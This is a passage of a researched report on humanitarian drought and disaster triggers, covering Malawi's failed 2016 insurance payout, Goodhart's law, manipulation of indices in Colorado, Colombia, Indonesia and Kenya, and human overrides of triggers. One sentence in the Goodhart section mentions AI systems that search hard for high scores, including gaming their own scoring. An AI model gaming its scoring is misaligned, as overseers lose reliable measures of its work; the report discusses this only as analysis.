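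According to Reeves, the insurer's staff were more candid in a closed presentation than in the press release, describing a "perfect storm" of inaccuracies that all pushed the estimate the same way. An earlier analysis had found that changing the model's maize assumption raised the number of people affected, but not by enough to trigger a payout. e-Pact's evaluators could not confirm that the maize assumption fully explained the miss, though they thought it was a significant cause. Their view seems the fairest reading of the evidence. Correcting the assumption was enough to make the policy pay, but that doesn't show that the rest of the model was sound.

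The five-year benchmark is harder to defend than the crop setting because its flaw was visible without new data. Most of the previous five seasons had been drier than the long-run average, so 2015/16 looked abnormally dry in only two districts, and the model could count people as affected only there. Under such a benchmark, another bad year after a run of bad years counts as normal, just when families have the least left to sell. The insurer calculated that a policy would have paid $15.6 million for 2014/15, after which about 2.8 million people were short of food. Malawi received about half that payout for 2015/16, after which 6.7 million people were short of food by the final count.

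However, ActionAid's comparison of 20,594 with 6.5 million overstates the model's error. The field assessment counted everyone who could not meet their food needs, whatever the reason. Floods and drought had damaged the 2015 harvest, the national grain reserve was nearly empty, and maize prices had risen by more than 60%. Africa RiskView was meant to isolate the effect of one season's rain. Even a perfectly specified rainfall model would therefore have left part of the remaining gap between 2 million and 6.5 million, a basis risk that the policy's designers had accepted. Reeves replies that such a policy is worth least when people are most vulnerable. That is a good argument against tying relief to rainfall alone, but it doesn't show that the model malfunctioned.

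### An error that came to light because people objected

The insurer had no set procedure for reviewing a decision not to pay. It followed up on the model's results after each season, but e-Pact found that it did not check conditions on the ground before deciding whether to pay. The investigation began because officials refused to sign a report, and journalists and campaigners took up the case from about May.

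There are conflicting accounts of what happened next. A senior Malawian official told Reeves that the insurer's staff turned down a request for a review, so the government had to take its case to the board. The insurer said there was no negotiation, only an agreement to change the reference crop. In September a newspaper reported that the finance minister had said the two sides had agreed on $4 million, about half the eventual sum. The lower figure could be a sign of bargaining, as Reeves suggests, or of an unfinished calculation.

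Either way, the objection succeeded under unusually favourable conditions. The government had its own field assessment and officials who understood the model, the national emergency was obvious, and the two estimates differed by a factor of more than 300. If the model had estimated that 1.2 million people were affected, the policy would still have paid nothing, but the insurer could have attributed the difference to ordinary basis risk, and perhaps nobody would have surveyed the farmers.

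Complaints also tend to reveal only the droughts that the index missed, because a government that receives money for a drought that never came has little reason to refuse to sign the report. The rural communities that ActionAid interviewed had the most direct knowledge of the harvest, but they couldn't object because they had never heard of the policy.

Besides the eight months' delay, correcting the error this way had another drawback, which was that the insurer issued the amended policy after the season was over and everyone knew the result. Germany, one of the insurer's main funders, said publicly that the case must not become a precedent for negotiating payouts when a policy's conditions had not been met. Index insurance is supposed to be fast because nobody has to argue about losses, and it loses that advantage if every miss leads to an argument. But holding Malawi to the original settings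 would have meant refusing to pay because of a mistake about seed.

### How much the settings matter

While the payout was going through, the insurer asked the World Bank to review its model. In *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness Analysis*, Bavandi (2017) reran more than 30 years of Malawian seasons with different settings, first changing one at a time and then several together. Bavandi found that the length of the crop's growing period was the most influential setting for Malawi. In bad years, the largest effect of a single plausible change was to lower the estimated response cost by $115 million, when the average estimate for such years was $78 million.

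Changes to the settings lowered the estimates more often than they raised them, although the new crop setting raised the estimate in 2016. Combinations of plausible changes could add $200 million in one year and subtract $150 million in another, with no clear bias. The insurer therefore couldn't have protected Malawi by adding a fixed margin to every estimate.

In two out of three bad years, the results stayed within $50 million of the original estimate. That margin is large relative to the policy's threshold of $58.58 million. For an average bad year, it gives a range of $28 million to $128 million, which runs from no payout to one of about $19 million, so choices that look like technical details can decide whether a country is paid.

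The study took five days, and its ranges included some combinations that Bavandi considered unlikely. It tested only how stable the model was, not whether it was right. Bavandi thought the results fairly good for a place with so little data, and recommended warning each country about the three or four settings that mattered most. For Malawi, that warning would have listed the length of the maize season first.

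### What the insurer has changed

Malawi did not renew its policy for 2016/17, mainly out of frustration with the late payout, but it had returned by 2020/21. The model's settings for that season were different. It used both 100-day and 120-day maize and a ten-year benchmark, and it required follow-up rain before assuming that farmers had sown successfully. It estimated that drought had affected about 80,000 people, and the policy rightly paid nothing, since other forecasters expected an excellent harvest. However, this was an easy test because rainfall was 68% above normal.

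A payout followed in 2022. African Risk Capacity's *Process Evaluation to Help Countries Improve Their Operational Plan and Implementation* (2024) reports that households received 50 kg of maize or a cash payment each month for one to three months.

*Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity* (Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model for Malawi has improved substantially, in part because the country was divided into farming zones. Malawian officials had told ActionAid that they wanted separate cover for different regions from the start. The evaluators still heard complaints about missing data and complexity. In Mauritania, officials trusted the model so little that they had their right to appeal written into its documentation.

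The process for handling disputes improved much less. Ward and colleagues examined 16 drought payouts made between 2020 and 2023 and found a median wait of 116 days from the end of the season to payment. Excluding the cases where the model disagreed with losses on the ground, the median was 68 days. Eight years after Malawi's officials refused to sign, the evaluators were still recommending a standard, faster way to handle such disagreements and a fundamental external review of the drought model.

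In African Risk Capacity's *ARC Management Response/Action Plan* (2024), the insurer accepted both points. After a technical review that September, it promised clearer procedures for checking results on the ground, a choice of other drought indices, and objective policy wording on when data count as having failed. If the data failed, the insurer would switch to a fallback dataset or set of model settings. Agreeing on the fallback beforehand could replace months of argument with a rule, as long as the fallback does not share the original's mistake. A fallback that also assumed 120-day maize would not have helped in 2016. Most of these reforms were planned for 2025 to 2029, with no more specific date.

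The insurer has also tried paying earlier, with EU-supported pilot policies in Malawi and Zambia that pay during the season if poor early rains point to a drought. The Intra-ACP Disaster Risk Reduction Programme's *Enabling Early Drought Response Through Anticipatory Insurance*, which draws on the insurer's 2025 annual report, records a payment of $311,000 for Malawi in 2024/25. The model estimated that drought could affect up to 9 million Malawians that season, which would make the payment about 3.5 cents per person. Work to add seasonal forecasts to the product was still under way.

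Paying early might have helped in 2016. The mid-season estimate of 4 million people was much closer to the field assessment than the final estimate was, and under the policy's formula it would have produced a payout of about $29.5 million. But if the late rains had saved the harvest, as the final estimate implied, the same payment would have been a false alarm.

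## What happens to an index once money depends on it?

Malawi's drought index failed even though nobody was trying to influence it. A trigger also gives people a reason to influence the index, because a small change in one number can release millions of dollars.

Two social scientists described the general problem in the 1970s. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more decision-makers rely on a social indicator, the more others will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says the two noticed the problem independently, Campbell first. Most people now know the problem as Goodhart's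 law, in the form "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Campbell's claim is about corruption, but Goodhart's applies even when no one cheats, because using an index can be enough to make it stop working.

### Four variants

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people tend to lump together. In its basic model, a regulator cares about a goal but can see only a proxy for it, and accepts every case in which the proxy reaches a threshold. Humanitarian triggers work the same way, so aid examples are easy to find.

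In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so picking cases with a high proxy also picks cases with a lot of noise. The district at the top of a drought list is probably dry, but its rain gauge probably also read too low.

In the extremal variant, the relationship between proxy and goal changes outside the usual range. In an ordinary year, each lost centimetre of rain might slightly reduce a family's harvest. In a terrible year, the family has already eaten its seed and sold its oxen, so another lost centimetre does far more harm. A formula fitted to ordinary years would underestimate need in the worst ones. Instruments can have the same problem. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so a cyclone trigger that relied on one could miss the worst storms.

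In the causal variant, the regulator's own actions break the link between the index and what it is meant to measure. Suppose an agency uses the price of maize as a proxy for hunger, then lowers the price by selling cheap grain in the main market. The index improves, but families with no money still can't buy food. Malawi's promotion of fast-maturing maize also changed the link between rain and harvests, though the insurer's outdated crop setting was an honest modelling mistake.

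In the adversarial variant, someone with different goals influences the proxy. An official whose district gets aid when harvests are bad has a reason to report bad harvests. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category, named after a possibly apocryphal story in which the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A scheme that paid clinics for each malnourished child registered with them could fail similarly, because a clinic would lose money whenever it discharged a recovered child.

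The regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law occur even if nobody reacts to the index. A drought trigger is meant to pick out extreme seasons, so both will affect it even if everybody is honest. Manheim and Garrabrant wrote partly with AI in mind, because a system that searches harder for high scores makes these effects worse, including when it games its own scoring.

### Why an index of 3 can mean a need of 1.5

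The regressional variant is easy to calculate. Suppose need varies between districts with a variance of 1. The index equals need plus noise, and the noise averages zero, has nothing to do with need and also has a variance of 1. If both follow bell curves, a district whose index is *I* above average has

*expected need above average* = *I* × *variance of need* / (*variance of need* + *variance of noise*).

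For a district whose index is 3 above average, this gives 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5. The other 1.5 is the noise we should expect in a reading that high. An agency that paid in proportion to the index would pay, on average, for twice the district's real excess need.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, calls this the easiest variant to beat, because a designer who knows how noisy the index is can correct for it using Bayes' rule. Here the correction is to halve the index, which leaves the districts in the same order. A district with an index of 3 still has greater expected need than one with an index of 2.

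Ranking districts by expected need instead of the raw index can change their order when some have better instruments than others. Suppose district A has one old gauge, a noise variance of 1 and an index of 3. Its expected need is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. District B has many gauges, a noise variance of 0.25 and an index of 2.5, so its expected need is 2.5 × 1/1.25 = 2. District B should get help first, even though district A has the higher index.

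The correction also depends on the noise following a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the effect is weak with bell-curve noise. But if huge errors are much more common than huge needs, then among the highest index values, a higher index can mean lower need. For example, if rain gauges occasionally break and record no rain all season, a reading of half the normal rainfall probably means a drought, but a reading of zero probably means a broken gauge. A trigger that treated zero as the worst drought would send the most money to the places with broken gauges.

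*Embedded Agency* considers the extremal variant harder to foresee, because the change occurs outside the observed range. Drought triggers were operating outside that range during the record El Niño of 2026.

### Tampering with rain gauges in Colorado

The US government subsidises insurance that pays farmers when less rain falls than usual. The farmers don't have to show that they lost anything, so they can get the same payout from a gauge that records too little rain as from a real shortage.

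Two farmers from Springfield, Colorado, Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, pleaded guilty to conspiring to make rain gauges record too little rain. According to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, a press release by the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, the conspirators tampered with gauges in southeastern Colorado between July 2016 and June 2017. They filled gauges with silicone, cut their wires, tipped over the buckets that collected rain and covered gauges with farm equipment, which for Jagers was typically a disc plough blade. Some of the gauges belonged to a federal agency and supplied data to the National Weather Service. A CBS report, quoted in Super Punch's *Ranchers convicted of tampering with rain gauges to defraud the federal government* (2024), lists damaged gauges in eight towns in Colorado and Kansas and says some were covered with cake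 pans and pie tins.

The two men agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle civil claims and $3.1 million in restitution. The restitution is the better guide to how much the scheme took, because it repays losses, while the civil settlement can include penalties. Esch received two months in prison and Jagers six.

The criminal case covers one year, but the tampering may have lasted much longer. The Colorado Sun reports that a farmhand who had tampered with some of the gauges told the government the tampering went back ten years. The farmhand had earlier sought hush money from the farmers and wanted a share of any settlement, so the estimate is not neutral. But if it is even roughly right, false readings went into official weather records for years.

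The case shows that people will physically attack a sensor when enough money depends on it, but not how common this is. Two convictions are little evidence of how honest other policyholders are or how many people were never caught.

### Colombia's poverty score

In Colombia the tampering was on a far larger scale, and most of it seems to have happened on paper. In the 1990s the government began a Census of the Poor, which scored each family from 0 (poorest) to 100 using answers about its housing, utilities, education, members and income. Urban families that scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the scoring software, but municipalities carried out the interviews and processed the answers.

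*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that the number of families dropped sharply exactly at the cutoff, and that this drop coincided with the release of the formula to local officials. Their 2010 draft gives the details, using records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. Before the release, which came sometime after July 1997, many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities did an unusually large number of interviews around elections. From 1998, families clustered just below the cutoff of 47, and the drop grew until 2003. Household surveys that had no effect on benefits showed no such drop.

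Camacho and Conover also looked for families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical. They flagged about 415,000 people, roughly 2% of the records. Of these, 97% had scores below the cutoff, compared with about half of people in a 1993 national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same supervisor and data-entry clerk.

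Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, and most matched the official ones, so a check on the arithmetic would have found little wrong. The match suggests that people had changed the answers and let the official software produce the score they wanted.

They interpret the pattern as mostly political, with local politicians lowering scores to win votes. In line with this, the gap at the cutoff was larger where mayoral elections were closer, and there are signs it was smaller where more people read newspapers. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports that the manipulation amounted to about 7% of Colombia's budget for health and social security.

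The timing is strong evidence that releasing the formula mattered, but it doesn't isolate the effect. Every municipality got the formula at about the same time, so there was no comparison group without it. Over the same years, the public was learning that only a low score would bring benefits, which gave politicians more reason to hand out low scores.

### Hidden televisions in Indonesia

An experiment in Indonesia found much less distortion, at least in what people bought. The government there decides who gets aid partly by predicting each family's income from interviews about its housing and possessions. Economists worried that families might stop buying useful things in order to look poor.

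In *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) tested this by changing the government's real questionnaire in 2015, when interviewers visited 25 million households. They randomly assigned the country's 34 provinces to different versions. Interviewers asked families in some provinces whether they had a flat-screen television, and families in the others how many rooms they had. A second pair of questions, on mobile phone SIM cards and modern toilets, varied in the same way.

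The researchers then compared the provinces using a separate national survey of about 300,000 households, whose answers did not affect aid. In March 2016, families in the provinces with the television question were 15% less likely to report owning a television. A year later that difference had disappeared. The other three questions had no detectable effect.

Sales data showed that families had hidden televisions rather than gone without them. Sales would have had to fall by 61% to explain a 15% fall in ownership within about six months, but the researchers could rule out a fall in sales of more than about 4%. The number of active SIM cards did not detectably change either, though that estimate is less precise.

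This should reassure anyone who worries that aid makes people poorer by discouraging them from buying things. It is less reassuring about the accuracy of the index, because the government's formula uses what families report rather than sales data. The experiment also couldn't measure lying in the aid interviews, since interviewers asked about televisions in only some provinces. Families had more to gain from lying in an aid interview than in an unrelated survey, so the 15% figure may well be too low for the aid interviews.

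The Indonesian system was harder to game because its questionnaire covered 34 housing characteristics and possessions, and only a few officials in Jakarta knew the formula. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that hiding a television could raise many families' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other new questions. A television is also easier to hide than a room. The researchers suspect that simpler rules would cause more distortion, and mention the charity GiveDirectly, which originally chose households by whether they had a thatched roof.

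### Paying Kenyans to beat a formula

A designer who expects people to game an index can try to allow for it in advance. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The researchers built an app that recorded how people used their phones, similar to the apps many Kenyan lenders use to decide who gets a loan. Manipulation is a real problem for such lenders. One lost $30,000 in a day to a fraudster who had used 30 SIM cards to work out its formula.

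For the first few weeks, the researchers measured how people normally used their phones and how much they would change that use for money. One offer paid 12 shillings, about 12 cents, for every incoming call. People found it easier to change outgoing messages than incoming ones, and easier to change texts than calls. The number of texts they sent was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people they called during working hours.

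In the researchers' model, the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change. If a person earns *β* for each extra action, and taking *d* extra actions costs them ½*cd*², they will take *β*/*c* extra actions. Suppose each extra call or text earns 4 shillings, and *c* is 2 for calls and 0.1 for texts. The person will then make 2 extra calls and send 40 extra texts.

An ordinary statistical method would give texts a large weight if the number sent was a good predictor of income before anyone had a reason to send more. The robust method chooses the weights that will predict best after people have responded to them, so it gives less weight to whatever people can easily change. If everyone sent 40 extra texts, the designer could subtract 40, but some people are better at gaming the formula than others, and they aren't necessarily the ones it is meant to find.

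In the final stage, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified them as having a high income or some other characteristic. The researchers randomly varied whether the app used an ordinary or a robust formula, and whether people could see the formula. Showing people the formula worsened performance by 23% for the ordinary formula and 9.3% for the robust one. Both estimates are uncertain, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, but the robust formula's advantage is fairly clear.

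From the start, even the best formula could barely distinguish rich users from poor ones, because phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in people's incomes. People also had only a week for each challenge. A community that faced the same formula for years, with more money at stake, would probably find better ways to game it.

The usual alternative is to keep the formula secret and update it after people find ways around it. In a simulation designed to show how badly this can work, Björkegren and colleagues found that a designer might have to announce over a thousand formulas, and watch people respond to each, before the process settled. A lender can update its formula every month, but a drought trigger that fires once in four years would give its designers only about five chances to learn in two decades.

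### What makes an index hard to influence

These cases come from crop insurance, welfare programmes and an experiment with phones, not from humanitarian triggers. They show how people can manipulate an index, but not how often they do it to triggers. They can still help identify which triggers are most exposed.

The risk of manipulation depends mostly on who controls the data. Colorado's farmers could drive up to the rain gauges, and Colombia's municipalities filled in the forms. Chad's trigger uses a seasonal rainfall forecast, which nobody in the country can physically tamper with, so OCHA could publish the formula with little risk. Triggers that depend on national data are more exposed, because the government that measures the drought may also benefit from the payment. Malawi is in this position because it uses only triggers that its own agencies can monitor. For disease outbreaks the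 incentives conflict, because a government that confirms more deaths may unlock money but also risks travel bans.

Designers can reduce the risk by requiring agreement between sources that different people control. CERF's cyclone framework for Haiti draws on data from three separate institutions, so tampering with one institution's data might not change the outcome.

The size of the potential gain and who receives it also matter. Suppose a trigger pays $50 to each of 2,000 households in a district. One household has little reason to risk prison for $50, but a local politician could claim credit for all $100,000. Colombia fits this pattern. A trigger that pays whole districts may therefore give local politicians a reason to manipulate the index even if few households have one.

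The way a scheme pays out affects when people are tempted to manipulate its index. Suppose a scheme pays $4 million once plant growth falls to 80% of average. If the true figure is 81%, lowering the reading by one point is worth the full $4 million, but at 95% it is worth nothing. If the scheme instead paid $200,000 for each point below 100%, up to the same maximum, one point would be worth $200,000 in either season. The single threshold creates a much bigger temptation, but only in seasons when the index is close to it, and auditors know which seasons those are. A single threshold also makes cheating easier to spot afterwards. Colombia's manipulation stood out because scores clustered below one number, and a graded benefit might not have produced that pattern.

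Protecting an index from manipulation can make it a worse measure of need. The data that are hardest to manipulate usually come from satellites and global forecasts, which don't directly measure whether people are going hungry. Malawi's drought model used no interviews, so a farmer or an official could hardly have faked a drought, but the model could also miss a real one. Household interviews would have revealed the hunger, but they are easier to manipulate. Colombian officials falsified interviews, and Indonesian families have a reason to hide their televisions from interviewers.

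### Should the formula be public?

Colombia's experience is the best argument for keeping the formula secret, as Indonesia and most other governments that score households this way do. But secrecy has drawbacks that a study of cheating doesn't measure. People can't check a secret formula for mistakes, and Malawi's officials were able to challenge their drought model partly because they knew how it worked. Secrecy also prevents people from planning around a payment, and letting them plan was one of the main reasons to agree on a trigger in advance.

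A secret formula will also probably leak if thousands of local officials need it to do their jobs, and the designers may not notice. People would then be gaming an index that nobody outside could inspect. Björkegren and colleagues argue that a robust formula is therefore useful even to someone who plans to keep it secret.

The Kenyan results suggest a way to decide whether to publish a formula. If publishing it would make it 9% less accurate, a designer can ask whether the chance to find errors and build trust justifies that loss. Malawi's wrong crop setting distorted the drought estimate by far more than 9%, so finding errors can easily justify it. But the loss could be much greater than it was in Nairobi if the index depends on what people report about themselves.

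For most weather triggers, agencies should have little reason to keep the formula secret. Publishing a formula helps a cheat only if the cheat can change the data that go into it, so an agency that uses forecasts and satellite data can publish everything. When some of the data come from local gauges or interviews, the agency can still publish the formula and protect the data with spare gauges, repeat interviews and checks for suspicious patterns like Colombia's identical answers. Secrecy makes most sense for the weights in a household questionnaire, because anyone can change an answer and checking millions of them is expensive.

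### Pressure from the people who pay

Donors and insurers can influence a payout without tampering with a gauge, because they help choose the threshold. A trigger that releases $4 million once every three years on average costs about $1.33 million a year, while one that releases it once every five years costs $800,000. Budgets are limited, so choosing the cheaper trigger isn't improper. The problem is presenting a threshold chosen to fit a budget as the point at which people need help.

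Extra conditions can have the same effect less visibly. Suppose a scheme pays only when six conditions are met, and each one holds in 90% of the disasters that deserve money. If the conditions are independent, all six hold in only 53% of those disasters. Because each condition looks reasonable by itself, a donor worried about false alarms can find a reason to add another. Real conditions overlap, so the scheme would usually miss fewer disasters than this, but the people who go without money when it does had no part in negotiating the conditions.

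The World Bank's pandemic insurance, with its six conditions, is the nearest example among aid schemes. Madhav and colleagues suggest that investors may have wanted the growth condition, but that doesn't show that anyone chose it to avoid paying. Malawi's five-year benchmark also held down payouts, but it could just as easily have been a poor technical choice. The evidence of deliberate pressure to limit payouts is therefore much weaker than the evidence of tampering in Colorado and Colombia.

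Agencies can face pressure to lower a framework's threshold, because a framework that never fires is hard to justify to donors. If donors judge agencies by how many frameworks they have or how many people they reach, agencies may also set up more frameworks without funding, or reach more people with only a warning.

The backtest can become a target as well. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* treats overfitting, in which a model matches the quirks of its past data, as an instance of Goodhart's law. Thirty years of records contain only about six one-in-five-year droughts, so a designer who tries enough combinations of thresholds, months and regions will probably find one that would have caught all six, partly by luck. That combination will look excellent to a donor but do worse in the seventh drought. Designers can guard against this by choosing the rule using some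 of the years and testing it once on the rest, but with so few droughts even this test leaves a lot of uncertainty.

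## Does letting people override a trigger improve decisions?

A trigger with a faulty index will still release or withhold money unless someone has the power to override it. An override is a human decision to act against what the trigger or model indicates, either by releasing aid when the rule would withhold it or by withholding aid when the rule would release it.

### Between automatic payment and a committee

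CERF's cyclone framework for Cuba, which took four minutes to go into effect, is almost fully automatic. In some other schemes, officials are asked to confirm that the conditions hold. In CERF's framework for Haiti, for example, the country's weather service confirms the storm track. Confirmation can catch a faulty reading, but it can also become a veto, as it did for Ethiopia's flood triggers in 2024. CARE lists approval processes among the main reasons frameworks fail to activate.

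A trigger with separate stages for preparing and acting leaves room for judgement between the two. According to allAfrica, the World Food Programme launched its logistics in Cuba for Hurricane Melissa when the data had passed the first trigger and were approaching the second.

According to van den Homberg, Gevaert and Georgiadou (2020), in *The Changing Face of Accountability in Humanitarianism*, Red Cross and Red Crescent plans with more than three days' lead time should include a stop mechanism, which halts further work if the forecast changes and the work is no longer needed. If the trigger fires and no disaster follows, the national society doesn't have to return the money.

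Once an agency has started acting, it should stop only if the forecast falls well below the original threshold. In the earlier example, acting costs 100, averts a loss of 400 and is worthwhile above a 25% chance of disaster. Suppose the agency has spent 40 when a new forecast arrives, and half-finished aid is useless. Finishing costs another 60 and can still avert the whole 400, so it is worthwhile at any chance above 60/400, or 15%. The agency should therefore still finish if the forecast has fallen to 24%.

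In the Red Cross typhoon plan in the Philippines, a model selects the municipalities without human involvement, and local committees then choose the households. Red Cross staff had earlier compared the model's predictions with their own field experience, and the developers refined the model in response.

A reserve fund pays for disasters that the rule misses, without changing the rule. The World Bank's cash window did this for Ebola in Congo, where the rigid conditions of the pandemic insurance had blocked a payout. The *Pilot phase Review* (2025) from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) describes a more improvised arrangement in Pakistan in 2025. The Pakistan Red Crescent's small flood plan covered the Kabul River basin, but much of that year's flooding came from cloudbursts outside the plan's areas, so the trigger never fired. A larger plan was awaiting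 final approval when conditions on the Chenab and Indus rivers met its triggers at the end of August. IFRC's emergency fund couldn't pay under an unapproved plan, but the German Red Cross and Germany's foreign office could.

The rules for overriding a trigger are still unsettled. The same review asks the federation to clarify whether a national society may activate one of these simpler plans when the formal trigger has not fired, who has the authority to decide, and how much information they need.

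### How often a reversal has to be right

Suppose a trigger makes the wrong decision in 20 of 100 seasons, and people reverse 15 of its decisions. If 6 of the reversals are right, they remove 6 errors, but the other 9 create new ones. The total rises to 20 − 6 + 9 = 23. If 10 are right, the total falls to 20 − 10 + 5 = 15. In general,

*errors after* = *errors before* + *reversals* − 2 × *right reversals*.

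Overrides therefore reduce the number of errors only if people are right more than half the time when they disagree with the rule.

That is hard because the rule is usually right. Someone who overrode 15 decisions at random would reverse about 3 errors and spoil 12 good decisions, leaving 29 errors in total. Reviewers who are right about 6 of 15 overrides are twice as good as chance at finding the rule's mistakes, but they still make the decisions worse. A better rule is even harder to improve on. If it erred in only 5 seasons out of 100, reviewers would have to be ten times as good as chance to avoid making the decisions worse.

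### Releasing aid is different from withholding it

Counting errors treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. In the running example, a miss costs 300 and a false alarm costs 100, so the direction of an override matters as much as its accuracy. The table below assumes that the rule's 20 errors are 10 misses and 10 false alarms, and that all 15 reversals go in the same direction.

| Right reversals out of 15 | Errors (20 before) | If all 15 release aid | If all 15 withhold aid |
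|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | Losses fall by 900 | Losses rise by 2,100 |
| 10 | 15 | Losses fall by 2,500 | Losses rise by 500 |

Preventing one miss offsets three false alarms, so reviewers who release aid need to be right 25% of the time to break even, while those who withhold it need to be right 75% of the time. The less accurate reviewers therefore do good if they only release aid, even though they increase the number of errors, and the more accurate reviewers reduce errors but still do harm if they only withhold it.

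Officials' incentives strengthen the argument for an override that can release aid but not withhold it. Officials whose careers suffer three times as much from a false alarm as from a miss will be tempted to withhold aid far too often, and a one-way override prevents them from doing so. The plan can still include a stop mechanism, as long as it sets the conditions for stopping from the start.

The argument depends on having enough money. Suppose a fund can afford only one more payment this year, and staff spend it on a false alarm. If a disaster follows, the fund can't avert the loss of 400, so the false alarm has cost 400, more than a miss would. Staff will also be pressed to release money rather than withhold it, because few people lobby against receiving aid. Without a limit, a one-way override could become a much lower threshold that nobody had agreed to. A separate, fixed reserve for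 overrides would limit the damage, because bad releases could exhaust the reserve but not the money behind the rule.

### The Start Fund's panels

The Start Fund has no trigger to override, because people decide each case. Start Network, an association of aid agencies, launched it in 2014 to pay for responses to small and medium-sized crises that attract little money. Start Network's *Learning from Decision-Making* (2018) describes the process. An agency raises an alert, independent analysts write a briefing note, and other members answer a survey. Fund staff decide the easy cases. The rest go to a committee of at least five people from member agencies, chosen by rota. They receive the material one to three hours before a 30 to 60 minute call, where they vote on whether to pay and how much. Staff in the affected country then choose the projects. The process is meant to take 72 hours in total.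 Donors have no seat on these committees, according to the Scottish Government's *Humanitarian funding review*.

The fund has become a test of whether agencies can act ahead of violence, although Start Network's *Anticipating Conflict* acknowledges that the fund was not designed for that. Howson's *Rethinking anticipatory action in conflict situations* makes the case for using panels on the grounds that conflict has no consistent indicators on which to base a threshold, so agencies that insist on a fixed trigger can miss the chance to act. Almost 40% of activations in 2024 were in fragile and conflict-affected countries, according to ReliefWeb, though many of these were presumably for floods or drought.

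Colombia's Red Cross has tried the alternative, a fixed trigger, in its plan for people fleeing armed conflict. The federation approved the plan in March 2025. The plan's triggers include official documents, such as the minutes of a transitional justice committee. The plan is supposed to start work within 72 hours, but armed groups can cause officials to delay or suppress the documents that should trigger it.

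The panels' best-known early warning came from Burundi. *A tool for context analysis and scenario planning* (Klassen, 2019) recounts that agencies there alerted the Start Fund to rising tensions on 14 April 2015. Eleven days later the ruling party announced that the president would run for a third term, and by 18 May over 112,000 people had fled the country.

The alert for Nigeria's 2019 election is much harder to score. Agencies raised it on 11 February, five days before the planned vote, and the fund paid £215,000 for two projects. One gave relief kits to 645 households, and the other included cash and work with religious leaders to discourage violence. Start Network's *Alert 300* says that much of the predicted violence did not happen, which local agencies credited to both the election result and the project. The alert could therefore have been a false alarm, a success, or partly both.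 Drought triggers are easier to check because distributing seed doesn't affect rainfall.

Howson's article draws on the first comprehensive review of the fund's alerts for election tensions and conflict displacement. The review found that acting before a violent crisis peaks is feasible and promising, and that panels could act where fixed triggers were unsuitable or unavailable. It also acknowledged gaps in information and possible bias. Neither the article nor Start Network's summary reports what share of all alerts, or of refused alerts, were followed by the predicted crisis. Without those numbers, readers cannot tell whether the panels do better than a crude rule such as "pay before every close election in a country where the last one was violent".

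Older evidence suggests that the panels were inconsistent. Start Network's 2018 review covered the minutes of 64 funding decisions from the previous year, 64% of which were to pay. The panels had thirteen guiding questions but no agreement on which mattered most, and they made exceptions to every one. They judged 30 alerts to be late but still funded half of them. Some of that variation was surely good judgement about different crises, but if two panels would reach opposite decisions on the same alert, one of them must be wrong.

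In *Evaluation of Crisis Anticipation*, the Start Fund's own evaluators proposed a rule-based system for repeat alerts, such as those for Sri Lanka's floods (Turnbull, Moriniere and Tozier de la Poterie, 2020). Start Network moved in that direction in 2022, when it launched Start Ready, which uses fixed triggers for hazards that agencies can forecast. The Start Fund still handles cases by judgement. By May 2026 Start Ready covered 17 frameworks in 10 countries, according to the Anticipation Hub's *Learning from the Start Ready humanitarian pooled fund*. Its "National Reserves" pay for preparation, not for disasters that the triggers miss.

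This division of labour seems sensible. Designers can use data from a flood that returns every few years to write a rule and test it. A contested election happens only once under its particular circumstances, so there would be little data for a backtest.

### Evidence from courts and child protection

Researchers have measured overrides more carefully in other public services. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers compared judges who received similar cases but differed in how many people they released.

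In one study of judges who could override an algorithm, 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to dramatic recent events. An average across all the judges would have hidden this difference. The difference suggests giving the power to override to people with a good record, which requires someone to track how each person's overrides turn out.

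Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better in an unplanned test. They use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

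Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 such policies, is much more pessimistic. Green concluded that people mostly can't perform the checks these policies require, and that the promise of a human check can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. He proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. Allegheny County is a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim that people can't perform these checks, but it doesn't weaken the case for requiring evidence.

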